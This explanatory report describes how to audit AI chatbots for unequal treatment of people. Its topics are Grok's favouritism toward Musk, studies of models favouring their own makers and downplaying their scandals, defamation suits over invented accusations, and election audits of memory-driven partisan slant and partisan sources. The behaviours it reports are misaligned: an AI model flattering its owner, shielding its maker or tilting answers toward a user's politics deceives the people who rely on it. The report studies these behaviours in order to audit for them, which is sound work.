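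Willison also quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that an edited prompt fully explained the behavior, because a small edit would not push other companies' models so far. An instruction can trigger a behavior while training determines how strongly the model responds. An auditor who finds such an instruction should therefore also test how the model responds to similar ones.

### November 2025: ranking Musk above athletes and scientists

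In November 2025, Grok's replies on X began to favour Musk in almost any comparison. Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein* collected examples in which Grok ranked him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, smarter than Albert Einstein and the greatest person in modern history. Grok described James as the better athlete but counted Musk's long working weeks as a form of fitness. By choosing the criterion in this way, a model can favour someone without stating anything false.

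In a simple name swap, one user gave Grok the claim that falling population caused the collapse of the Roman Empire, attributing it either to Musk or to Bill Gates. According to his screenshots, Grok agreed with the claim when it was attributed to Musk and rejected it when it was attributed to Gates. A single pair of answers is weak evidence, but anyone could have repeated the test a hundred times.

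Musk said that users had manipulated Grok with "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to produce absurd answers. This poorly explains Grok's answers to a plain question about who is fitter, though it may explain the sillier examples, which multiplied once the joke had spread. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* notes that the praise began around the time of the Grok 4.1 update. xAI did not explain why the posts were disappearing and answered Engadget's questions by saying that the media lies.

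The best clue comes from comparing Grok on X with the private Grok chatbot. In The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird*, a reporter asked the private chatbot about Musk and James and got the answer that James had a significantly better physique. If both products ran the same model, the praise for Musk on X came from something specific to X, such as separate instructions or the surrounding posts. But they may have run different versions, and The Verge describes only one comparison. xAI had edited the published prompts three days earlier, adding, among other things, another instruction not to base answers on Musk's beliefs. The Verge found nothing in them that clearly explained the praise.

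The cause therefore remains unknown. It could be an unpublished instruction, the new version of the model, the posts in each thread, or some combination of these. The prompt edit and the new release came too close together to separate their effects by dating the change. A better test would have put the same questions to the old and new versions through the API, with and without the instructions used on X.

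### Telling a model which company made it

The Grok episodes don't show how much a model's identity matters on its own. Lehr and colleagues tested this by changing one line in the system prompt. As described earlier, GPT-4o preferred the name "GPT" through the API only when the prompt included the line "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI." Without that line, GPT-4o had no stable identity. When the researchers asked which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0, so they could give it a false identity as easily as the true one.

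They then applied the word-pairing task to chief executives. Each list had eight good words, such as "love" and "success", and eight bad ones, such as "agony" and "failure". An item counted in Sam Altman's favour if the model paired a good word with him or a bad one with his rival, so a score of 50% would mean no preference. In each comparison, the system prompt gave the model's true identity in 240 runs and the identity of the rival executive's model in another 240.

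| Model | Comparison | True identity | Rival's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Altman over Sundar Pichai (Google) | 38.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | Altman over Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | 80.2% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Pichai over Altman | 96.3% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Pichai over Amodei | 97.3% | 95.9% |

With an identity line naming it ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave Altman the favourable side of about 6 words in 16 (38%) against Pichai, compared with between 1 and 2 when the line named it Gemini. Pichai came out ahead under both identities, and first overall. The 29-point difference shows that GPT-4o has a bias towards its maker's chief executive, but that Altman's existing reputation outweighs it. An auditor who saw only the ChatGPT result might miss this bias.

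The assigned identity shifted preferences between companies more than preferences between executives. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google in 98% of items when told it was ChatGPT and in 10% when told it was Gemini. Lehr and colleagues suggest that the executives' fame anchors the results, since Pichai and Altman are better known than Amodei. Fame does not explain why Pichai did so much better than Altman, who is also well known, so the tone of what people have written about the two men may matter more than the amount.

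Lehr and colleagues compared a true identity with a false one but did not report the executives' results with no identity. The 29-point difference could arise because the true identity helps Altman, the false one hurts him, or both. For Gemini, the shift was only 1.4 points in each comparison, and for Pichai against Amodei it was not statistically significant. But scores above 95% leave little room to rise, so the small shift is weak evidence that Gemini is less affected.

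Two controls support identity as the cause. When the prompt read "You are not ChatGPT", GPT-4o's preference for GPT did not return, so the name alone was not enough to restore it. When the researchers told models that they were Kingo, a fictional chatbot, the models favoured Kingo's maker, which was also fictional and so could not have appeared in their training data.

Identity also affected how models judged their critics. The researchers asked GPT-4o to rate an invented job applicant, Jordan Lee, on a seven-point scale. When assigned the identity of ChatGPT, it gave Lee an average of 5.17 when the application praised GPT and dismissed Claude, and 5.00 when it did the reverse. When assigned the identity of Claude, it rated the application that praised Claude higher, by 5.14 to 5.05. These gaps are small, but even smaller ones can decide who makes a shortlist. Across the tests of applicants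 and software, the models favoured the option aligned with their assigned identity 65.6% of the time.

Telling the models to be "neutral and unbiased" barely reduced the bias. When Lehr and colleagues repeated six of these twelve tests with that instruction, the bias stayed the same in five and fell slightly in the other, and the overall rate dropped only to 64.9%. They take this as evidence that the models were not just playing a role. That is debatable, because a model playing ChatGPT could treat praise of ChatGPT as fair comment. Either way, an operator who adds an instruction to be neutral has no grounds for assuming that it worked.

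These models are from 2025 or earlier, but an audit of any model through the API can miss a preference that every user of the website encounters, because the website's instructions include the model's name.

### Loyalty to the maker in newer models

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models play down their makers' scandals. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, with 25 different requests for comment, and scored how favourable each response was. They registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to choose an analysis because it gave a striking result. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable about their own makers than about other companies. The study found no such evidence for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

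The measure of partiality runs from −1 to 1. A score of 1 would mean that a model responded entirely favourably about its own maker and entirely unfavourably about everyone else. xAI's models scored 0.15. Finke and Casper argue that this score understates the effect, because no usable model could come near 1. The result for Alibaba is less informative than the others because the search found only two stories about the company, and the researchers added ten by hand.

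One of the stories was a blog post about Grok's searches for Musk's views. When asked how a reader should change their behaviour towards xAI, Grok 4.3 said no changes were needed and praised the company's transparency. Finke and Casper chose this example because it was unusually favourable.

Loyalty also depends on the task. In *Extreme Self-Preference*, Gemini favoured Google in word pairs, but *Value Leakage* (2026) found the opposite when it asked models how likely language models were to lead to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at most tasks) by 2035. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 3.9% lower when the post it was responding to carried Google's name. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 gave the same estimates whether or not the post named OpenAI, although OpenAI's models had favoured their maker in Finke and Casper's test. A forecast gives a model less opportunity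 to excuse anyone than a discussion of a scandal does, which may explain the difference.

Both 2026 studies concern companies, and neither isolates how models treat a chief executive or a named critic. Finke and Casper also don't establish whether developers intended the partiality, caused it by accident or had no direct part in it. Giving models false identities, as Lehr and colleagues did, and then testing them on Finke and Casper's stories would narrow this down. If another company's model is told that it is Claude and starts excusing Anthropic's scandals instead of its real maker's, the stated identity is the main cause. If it still excuses its real maker's scandals, the preference probably comes from training.

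## Testing for false accusations against real people

A model usually does more harm by falsely accusing someone of a crime than by describing them coldly, and auditors test for the two differently. An accusation is either true or false, so an auditor can count the false ones about each person and check whether some people get more of them. Auditors can only assess warmth by comparing what the model writes about different people, because there is no correct level of warmth.

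The law makes a similar distinction. "Tobias Renn is a disgrace to the senate" is an opinion, which nobody can prove or disprove, and American and European law usually protect it. In the imaginary country, "A court convicted Renn of taking a bribe" is a true statement of fact. "A court convicted Renn of fraud" is false, and it may be defamation even though he was convicted of something else. "Several colleagues have accused Ingrid Halloway of fraud" may also be defamation if none has, but an auditor could easily let it pass because it sounds cautious.

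### What an American plaintiff has to prove

The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over statements its models made about him. Adams (2026), ruling in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists what a defamation claim needs under Delaware law. The statement must be defamatory, be about the plaintiff, and have reached a third party who would understand it as defamatory. It must also have caused injury, though for some kinds of statement the plaintiff need not prove a financial loss. Other states word the list differently.

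The plaintiff also has to show some fault. For a private person, negligence (a lack of reasonable care) is usually enough. A public figure has to prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence. This means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it has little to do with ill will. If the publisher is a company, the plaintiff must show this knowledge or recklessness in the particular people responsible for the publication.

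That rule is hard to apply to a chatbot. A newspaper editor has normally read a story before it appears, so a court can ask what the editor knew. A chatbot writes its answer only when the user asks for it, and nobody at Google or OpenAI reads it before the user does. The plaintiff therefore has to rely on what employees knew beforehand about the model's errors in general or about this one.

Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, is unlikely to protect AI companies. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh, explains why the law doesn't cover text that a company's own model composes.

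### How the American cases have gone

Mark Walters, a radio host who comments on gun rights, brought what was apparently the first suit of this kind, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). In May 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The summary falsely stated that the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. The journalist discovered the error within 90 minutes.

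A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, who had seen the warnings and knew that ChatGPT sometimes invents things, could not have taken the summary as fact. It also found that Walters was a public figure and could not show actual malice. Walters had argued that releasing a product known to invent things is negligent in itself. The court answered that this would make OpenAI liable without fault, and that Walters had not shown what a careful publisher would have done instead (Goldman, 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). Future plaintiffs may find that easier to show if testing for false accusations becomes routine.

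Starbuck's suit against Google differs from Walters's case because he says he warned the company before its models made the statements in dispute. In April 2025 he sued Meta over a chatbot that falsely placed him at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and he and Meta have since settled. In October 2025 he sued Google over 22 statements, including several about invented sexual assaults and one about a shooting that never took place. In nine of the 22, Google's models reported accusations that Starbuck says nobody had made.

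On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the Google case. Starbuck had written to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 statements came after those letters. Adams, who has not seen the letters, accepted that this could be evidence of actual malice if they identified the same falsehoods and the responsible employees then did nothing. At this stage, a Delaware judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether he could conceivably win, so the ruling is not a finding that Google defamed him.

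James Keene's case is about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997, then earned a pardon by going into prison as an FBI informant to gather evidence against a suspected serial killer, Larry Hall. Keene says that in 2025 AI Overviews described him as serving life without parole, once for the murders of three women. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reports that on 14 September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let the claim go ahead for three of the four overviews, but not for the one that called him a convicted drug trafficker.

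Google argued that readers could have checked the Wikipedia page linked in the summary. The judge thought a link made the summary more believable, because someone who searches for "Jimmy Keene net worth" is looking for facts and has no reason to doubt the answer. The journalist in the Walters case, by contrast, already knew that the chatbot he used made mistakes. Keene amended his complaint on 14 October and now alleges further errors as late as September 2026, including a claim that he dealt in guns. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) notes that he too must prove actual malice.

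Plaintiffs who are not public figures can prove defamation more easily. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, alleges that an AI Overview falsely said the state's attorney general was suing it. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading such claims, and the company puts its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's courts because Google had missed a deadline, without deciding who was right. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers the claim considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River is apparently a private party with evidence of lost money.

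In October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wrote to Google's chief executive to complain that its open-weight model Gemma, when asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, had described an incident with a state trooper during a 1987 election campaign. There was no such accusation, and she did not run for the state senate until 1998. Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but developers could still use it. Google said it had never meant the model for factual questions from the public.

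### European law

In Europe, people can also rely on data-protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation that processes personal data to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. People asking for a correction do not have to show that anyone believed the error, that it hurt their reputation or that the organisation was careless, and public figures do not have to prove actual malice. The rule covers minor errors such as a wrong birthday as well as serious ones such as a false claim of murder. If the organisation refuses, the person can complain to a regulator, which can order changes and impose fines.

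The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI under this law. The first, in April 2024, was about a public figure's date of birth, which ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block answers about the person but could not correct the date. The second, filed in Norway in March 2025, was on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. He has never faced any such charge, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

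The GDPR is awkward to apply to language models because it was written for records, and a model's parameters contain no entry for Holmen that an engineer could look up and change. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after OpenAI added web search, but noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model.

The regulation protects people, not companies, so it could not help two Munich publishers, Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary GeraMond. Google's autocomplete suggested adding the word "scam" to their names, and the AI Overview for that search began by wrongly confirming that the company was known for dubious business practices. *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Moody, 2026) reports that the Munich Regional Court traced the error to confusion with other companies. The court issued a temporary injunction in 2026 because it considered an AI Overview to be Google's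 own content, not a list of other people's. It also held that such text has no free-speech protection. Google announced an appeal, according to the magazine Security Management, and the ruling was not yet final.

In most of the American cases, the plaintiffs seek damages for harm already done, but the Munich case concerned an injunction, which orders a company to stop. The Munich court could therefore rule without deciding what any employee had known.

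### Whether some people attract more false accusations

Lawsuits can't show how often models accuse different kinds of people, because only someone who finds out about a false statement and can afford a lawyer will sue. There are also very few lawsuits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted nine in US courts by June 2026. They are more useful as evidence of how the errors arise, which matters because different causes put different people at risk.

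Sharing a name is one cause of false accusations. Jeffery Battle, a technologist, sued Microsoft in 2023 after its search engine Bing confused him with Jeffrey Battle, who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. The court sent the case to arbitration, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. The danger is greatest for a little-known person with a notorious namesake, because most of the text containing the name is about the namesake.

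People whose names appear near crimes for innocent reasons also seem to be at risk. An AI Overview placed Keene in Butner, North Carolina, where Hall, the man he informed on, is serving a life sentence. ChatGPT said that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for a bribery scheme that he had actually reported. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) covers his dispute with OpenAI. In 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described the German court reporter Martin Bernklau as the perpetrator of crimes whose trials he had covered. A language model can apparently link a name to the right crime but get the person's role wrong. This would make witnesses, lawyers, journalists and victims more likely to be falsely accused than people whom the model rates badly.

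Sometimes the model exaggerates a real record. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Sergii Grybniak of fraud over a sale of crypto assets, but the court ruled against him only for failing to register the sale, and he settled the rest without admitting anything. He is suing Google and X over AI answers saying that a federal court had found he committed fraud. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that one of Grok's sentences was right about the Commission and wrong only about the court. A model can make this kind of error only about people who have a record to exaggerate, so even if it makes them at random, it will make more of them about Renn than about Halloway.

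For obscure people, the evidence comes from research on errors in general. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed FActScore, a method of checking model-written biographies fact by fact, and found more errors about people with less written about them. They did not count accusations separately. Errors may not rise steadily with obscurity, because a model can decline to answer when a name is absent from its training data, so the people most at risk may be those who appear there only a few times.

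Of the possible explanations for false accusations, a model's dislike of the person is the most relevant to differential regard but has the least evidence. The misconduct task in the 2026 name-swap audit showed that names affect how severely models judge conduct described in a text. A model might plausibly also be more likely to invent misconduct for a politician with a low name score, but that is a different behaviour and needs its own test.

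Blackburn and Starbuck both go further and allege that Google's models are biased against conservatives. Starbuck's main evidence for deliberate bias is that Google's AI, when asked, admitted to an engineered bias against people with whom the company's executives disagree. Adams called the theory "sensational" but declined to reject it before discovery, the stage at which each side has to hand over evidence. Her ruling therefore neither confirms nor refutes it. The admission is poor evidence by itself, since it comes from the same system that, on Starbuck's account, invented an ex-wife for him. (The figure of 2,843,917 users who supposedly received falsehoods about him has the same source.)

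Meta's chatbot placed Starbuck at the Capitol, and so did four of the Google outputs from August 2025. This overlap suggests a less deliberate cause, since two rival companies are unlikely to have designed the same falsehood. Their models may have learned from similar text, or Google's may have picked up news coverage of the Meta suit, which by then had put his name beside "January 6" in many articles. Neither possibility rules out a political pattern in what the models learned. To find one, an auditor would have to ask the same questions about comparable people from several parties and count the false accusations against each group.

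### A test for false accusations

The auditor should choose people whose results can be compared. For each politician, the list should include others from every party with the same office, similar fame and a similar record. It also needs people who share a name with a convicted criminal, people whose work involves criminal cases, such as judges and court reporters, and some invented names as controls.

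Some questions should ask directly about misconduct, such as "Has Senator Halloway ever faced criminal charges?" These will find more errors, but they also make errors more likely, so the auditor should report their results separately. Other questions should be ordinary. The false murder claims about Keene came up in a search for his net worth, and the false accusation against Walters came up in a summary of a lawsuit he had nothing to do with. The auditor should ask each question in several wordings and start a new session every time. The auditor should also save a screenshot of the whole answer, because the judges in both the Starbuck and Keene cases could not tell whether users had seen a warning.

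The auditor then picks out every statement that the person did something wrong, faced an accusation or received a punishment, checks it against court records and reliable reporting, and labels it true, false or impossible to verify. A link in the answer counts as evidence only after someone has opened it and confirmed that it supports the statement. For each false statement, the auditor notes whether the model invented the accusation, took it from someone else's record or exaggerated a real one. A judge model can do the first sorting but may share the tested model's errors, so a person should check everything it flags and a sample of what it passes.

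Suppose an auditor collects 1,200 answers about each senator:

| | Halloway | Renn |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to answer | 30 | 240 |
| Invented an accusation | 3 | 4 |
| Used another person's record | 0 | 1 |
| Exaggerated a real record | 0 | 12 |
| Answers with a false accusation, excluding refusals | 3 of 1,170 (0.3%) | 17 of 960 (1.8%) |

The model falsely accuses Renn about seven times as often as Halloway, but 12 of its 17 errors about Renn exaggerate his one bribery conviction. Halloway has no conviction to exaggerate, so the auditor should compare those 12 errors with the results for other senators who have one. The difference in the remaining errors, 5 for Renn and 3 for Halloway, could easily be due to chance. The auditor should also report refusals separately, because a model that refused every question about Renn would never accuse him falsely but would still be treating him differently.

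The report should not repeat the false accusations beside the real names of private people. That would spread them, and could itself be defamatory.

### How many answers are enough

Serious errors can be rare and still matter, so a short test can easily miss them. If a model makes a false accusation in a share p of its answers, the chance of seeing at least one in n independent answers is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

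For an error that occurs once in 200 answers, p is 0.005. Setting the chance to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 ≈ 598

or about 600 answers. With 100 answers, the chance of seeing the error is only 39%. A convenient approximation is to divide 3 by the error rate, so an error that occurs once in 1,000 answers takes about 3,000.

If an auditor finds no false accusations in 600 answers, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.5%. If people ask a million questions a year about a senator, that could still mean up to about 5,000 false accusations a year.

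Comparing two people's error rates takes far more answers than finding one error. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 1 in 200 from a rate of 1 in 100, at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 4,700 answers for each person. Pooling many people from each party reduces the number needed per person, but the average can hide errors concentrated on a few people. Suppose a model is wrong in 30% of its answers about one senator and never wrong about the other 99. The average error rate across all 100 is 0.3%, so an auditor who reports only that figure would leave out the 30% rate for the one senator.

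Testing in two rounds takes fewer answers. Six answers about each of the 100 senators give an 88% chance (1 − 0.7⁶) of at least one error about the senator with the 30% rate. The auditor can then collect several hundred new answers about anyone with an error in the first round. The final figure should use only the new answers, because the people with the most errors in the first round tend to include those whose counts were high by chance. If 100 senators all had a true rate of 1 in 200 and the auditor collected 600 answers about each, the average would be three errors, but about three senators would have seven or more by chance.

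All these figures assume independent answers, so the 600 should come from many different questions.

### Correcting the error and blocking the name

A chatbot company cannot retract a false story the way a newspaper can, because the model writes a new answer each time. Keene says that Google apologised after each of his three complaints in 2025, but that in June 2026 new AI Overviews still described him as serving a life sentence.

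Some companies have reacted by blocking the person's name. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". The same happened with a few other names, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment. OpenAI later restored "David Mayer" and said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

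A name filter works immediately and needs no retraining, which helps a private person whom a chatbot has falsely accused of murder. But if 400 people in the imaginary country are called Tobias Renn, a filter that protects the senator also stops the other 399 from using the chatbot to edit their CVs, and stops a teacher from using it to write a report on a pupil with that name. Filters can also be abused, since anyone can put a blocked name on a web page to stop the chatbot from summarising the page.

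The filter would stop the false accusation, but it would also treat Renn and Halloway unequally. Voters who ask about Renn would no longer learn of his real conviction, while questions about Halloway would still get full answers.

Narrower filters do less damage. The company can block one claim about one person, but reworded versions may get through, as may versions that use a nickname. The false claims about James Keene appeared under "Jimmy". Adding web search helps when the model would otherwise guess, but the false claims about Keene and Wolf River both came with links to sources. A stricter rule would withhold any accusation unless the linked page makes the same accusation about the same person. Keene says the Wikipedia page cited for his supposed life sentence did not mention one, so a second model that compared the answer with the page should be able to catch the error. The rule would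 not catch a false claim in the source itself.

Disclaimers protect the company more than the person accused. OpenAI's warnings helped it defeat Walters's claim, but they would not have reassured the customer who cancelled the contract with Wolf River.

After any of these repairs, the auditor repeats the original questions, adding new wordings and namesakes. The auditor should count true statements about misconduct as well as false ones, because a model can reach zero false accusations by no longer mentioning anyone's convictions.

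## Testing how candidates are treated before an election

An election audit differs from the audits described so far mainly because it has a deadline. If a chatbot company corrects a false claim about a candidate after the polls close, the correction comes too late to help. The facts also change from week to week, and a slant too small to notice in one answer can reach a large share of voters. But elections give auditors pairs of people who want the same job at the same time, which are otherwise hard to find.

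### Pairs, deadlines and changing facts

Rivals for a seat are still not a true matched pair, because one of them often holds the seat already and models tend to know more about people in office. Suppose an auditor compares biographies of the candidates in 40 races. Party A holds 30 of the seats and Party B holds 10. The model writes 0.4 points more warmly about whoever holds the seat, and party makes no difference to it. Party A's candidates then come out ahead by

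(30 × 0.4 − 10 × 0.4) / 40 = 0.2 points

The auditor can remove this by calculating the gap separately for the seats each party holds (+0.4 and −0.4) and averaging the two, which gives zero.

The deadline for testing is the first day of early voting, not election day. Early voting in Texas began on 19 October 2026. The next day a video, probably made with AI, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's false claims. An audit finished in September could not have caught this. It makes sense to run the full audit early enough for the company to act on the results, then repeat a short version every day until the polls close.

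The auditor's list of correct answers goes out of date too. The election group States United examined nearly 1,000 AI answers from late 2025 and early 2026 about voting in six American states. It found that answers about candidates were often incomplete and that their main source was Wikipedia. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. Such errors probably affect candidates unequally, since an outdated answer does more harm to someone who entered the race last month than to someone with ten years in office. The auditor should therefore take the candidates from the official list, date every fact, and count a missing candidate as an error.

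### Answers that depend on who is asking

Most audits question a chatbot through the API or from a new account, so the chatbot has no information about the person asking. But ChatGPT's memory feature uses real users' histories. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University, reports an audit conducted in people's own accounts.

Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, the last days before the US midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their accounts. The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Some questions were about the Senate candidates' positions, the administration or local election news. Others named the issue the user cared about most and asked whom to vote for. Participants told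 the researchers which party they supported, but the researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT.

Two judge models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They received the four answers together in random order, with no indication of which ones had used memory.

The researchers repeated the test because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the memory setting stays the same. They took the average gap in slant between an answer with memory and one without, then subtracted the average gap between two answers in the same setting. Suppose one user's answers are rated +2 and +1 with memory, and 0 and 0 without. The four gaps between settings are 2, 2, 1 and 1, which average 1.5. The gaps within each setting are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. Memory accounts for the remaining 1.0.

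Across all participants, memory accounted for 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points, towards the user's own party. The average would shift by the same amount if one answer in twelve moved by a full point and the others stayed the same.

Some individual changes were much larger. When a Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices asked whom to vote for, the answer scored −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, the score went from 0 without memory to −3 with it, and the answer with memory recommended the Democratic candidate. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on. The sources and tone hardly differed between settings, so the slant seems to have come from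 what the answers emphasised.

An audit with fresh accounts cannot detect effects that depend on a user's history. An audit with real accounts can miss them too if it averages over all users. For example, if equal numbers of Ingrid Halloway's and Tobias Renn's supporters take part, and the answers each group receives move 0.08 points towards its own candidate, the average shift is zero. The auditor has to know whom each user supports and look at the groups separately.

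Researchers who cannot recruit users can simulate them. *AI Pandering* (2026) audited ChatGPT and Grok by having language models play people with different political views. This is cheaper than recruiting users, but a simulated partisan may reveal their politics far more plainly than a real user who mostly asks about nonpolitical topics such as recipes.

The Princeton figures are preliminary, and people willing to install such an extension may not be typical. The shift towards the user's own party is only just statistically significant. Still, the design is strong because it compares each user's answers with other answers to the same user, so a judge that always leans towards one party cannot create the effect. However, a judge might guess which answers used memory if they mention, say, the user's job. The comparison may also understate personalisation as a whole, since a model can often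 see a user's full name and rough location even with memory off.

Chatbots still sometimes recommend candidates, despite the count of only 2 recommendations in 576 answers. In the API study described earlier, GPT and Grok picked someone in most of the races. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter in Los Angeles who wanted to stop a Republican, Spencer Pratt, from getting through the mayoral primary. She asked Claude for strategic options, and it advised her to vote for Karen Bass rather than Nithya Raman. The voter had supplied the aim, so this was closer to tactical advice than to an endorsement, but Claude still chose between two named people. An auditor should include follow-up questions like hers, because the first answer in a conversation is usually the most guarded.

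### Neutral wording, slanted sources

Even an unbiased model can describe a candidate in a slanted way if its sources are slanted. On 25 September 2026, analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published a test of this in Politico under the headline "'Pink Slime' Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms". Pink slime is a nickname for partisan websites that look like local newspapers. The analysts asked seven chatbots election questions, using six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites as test cases.

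Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan news site, and only one answer labelled a site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text. ChatGPT cited these sites most often (70.8% of its answers) and Grok least often (29.2%). That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but with only 24 answers per chatbot, the order of the five in between could easily change in a second test.

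Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. This doesn't show that the chatbots favored left-leaning sites, because those networks had published much more during the period. The combined 48.2% may also be too high for election questions in general, if the analysts chose questions that the sites had covered. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, since it sells a browser extension that shows its ratings beside chatbot answers.

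*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) gives an example from a single race. NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann at the top of its answer, with the "most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon describes itself as a local news outlet but had published only 16 articles, all about McCann. It is one of 37 related sites that mostly promote Democrats. NPR could not find out who runs them, and the party's House campaign committee denied any involvement. Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so companies have some control over whether this happens.

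The Ballot Brief, a voter guide that one man built with AI, is a right-wing example. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes Washington Post tests in which ChatGPT cited the guide in 22% of its election answers and Copilot cited it in 75%. Other campaigns will presumably copy whatever works. A benchmark, *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026), already measures how much pages written for chatbots raise a candidate's visibility.

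Tone ratings do not detect the problem. Suppose Halloway and Renn are running against each other for president, and a chatbot describes them like this:

> Halloway has published a twelve-page plan to lower rents.
>
> Renn has expressed concern about rents.

Both sentences are true and neither is warm, so a judge model would probably rate them the same. But if Renn also has a twelve-page plan, and the search tool returned only a site that promotes Halloway, readers will conclude that he has no plan. To catch this, the auditor can list each candidate's main proposals from their own publications, count how many appear in the answer, and look up who owns each page the answer cites.

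The next step is to give the model a fixed set of pages that covers both candidates equally. If Renn's plan now appears, the search results caused the omission. If it is still missing, the model caused it. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) applies this kind of control to AI agents, using five questions about the midterms and articles that real chatbots had cited in September. The articles were difficult to balance by political side because the chatbots had cited too few right-leaning ones for three of the five questions. Balancing sources also doesn't ensure that they are accurate. The set for a question about the Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed included an article that wrongly attributed views about 9/11 to him.

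Voters who don't ask a chatbot will often use a search engine, so an auditor can ask both the same election questions to see whether the chatbot's answers are more or less slanted than the search results. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots passed on false stories less often than the first page of search results did, and mostly cited state-controlled media about as often.

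### Whether chatbots change votes

The best evidence that a chatbot can change votes comes from experiments on deliberate persuasion. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people chat with a model that argued for one of the two main candidates in a national election, then asked them how they would vote if the election were that day. The table compares people whose chatbot argued for a candidate with people whose chatbot argued for the rival.

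| Election | Candidate | Extra share who would vote for them, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
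| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

These figures combine a push towards one candidate with a push towards the other. American participants shifted 2.1 points towards Harris and 1.4 towards Trump from before the chat to after it. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising at less than one point. They add that about a third of the American participants' change in attitude remained a month later.

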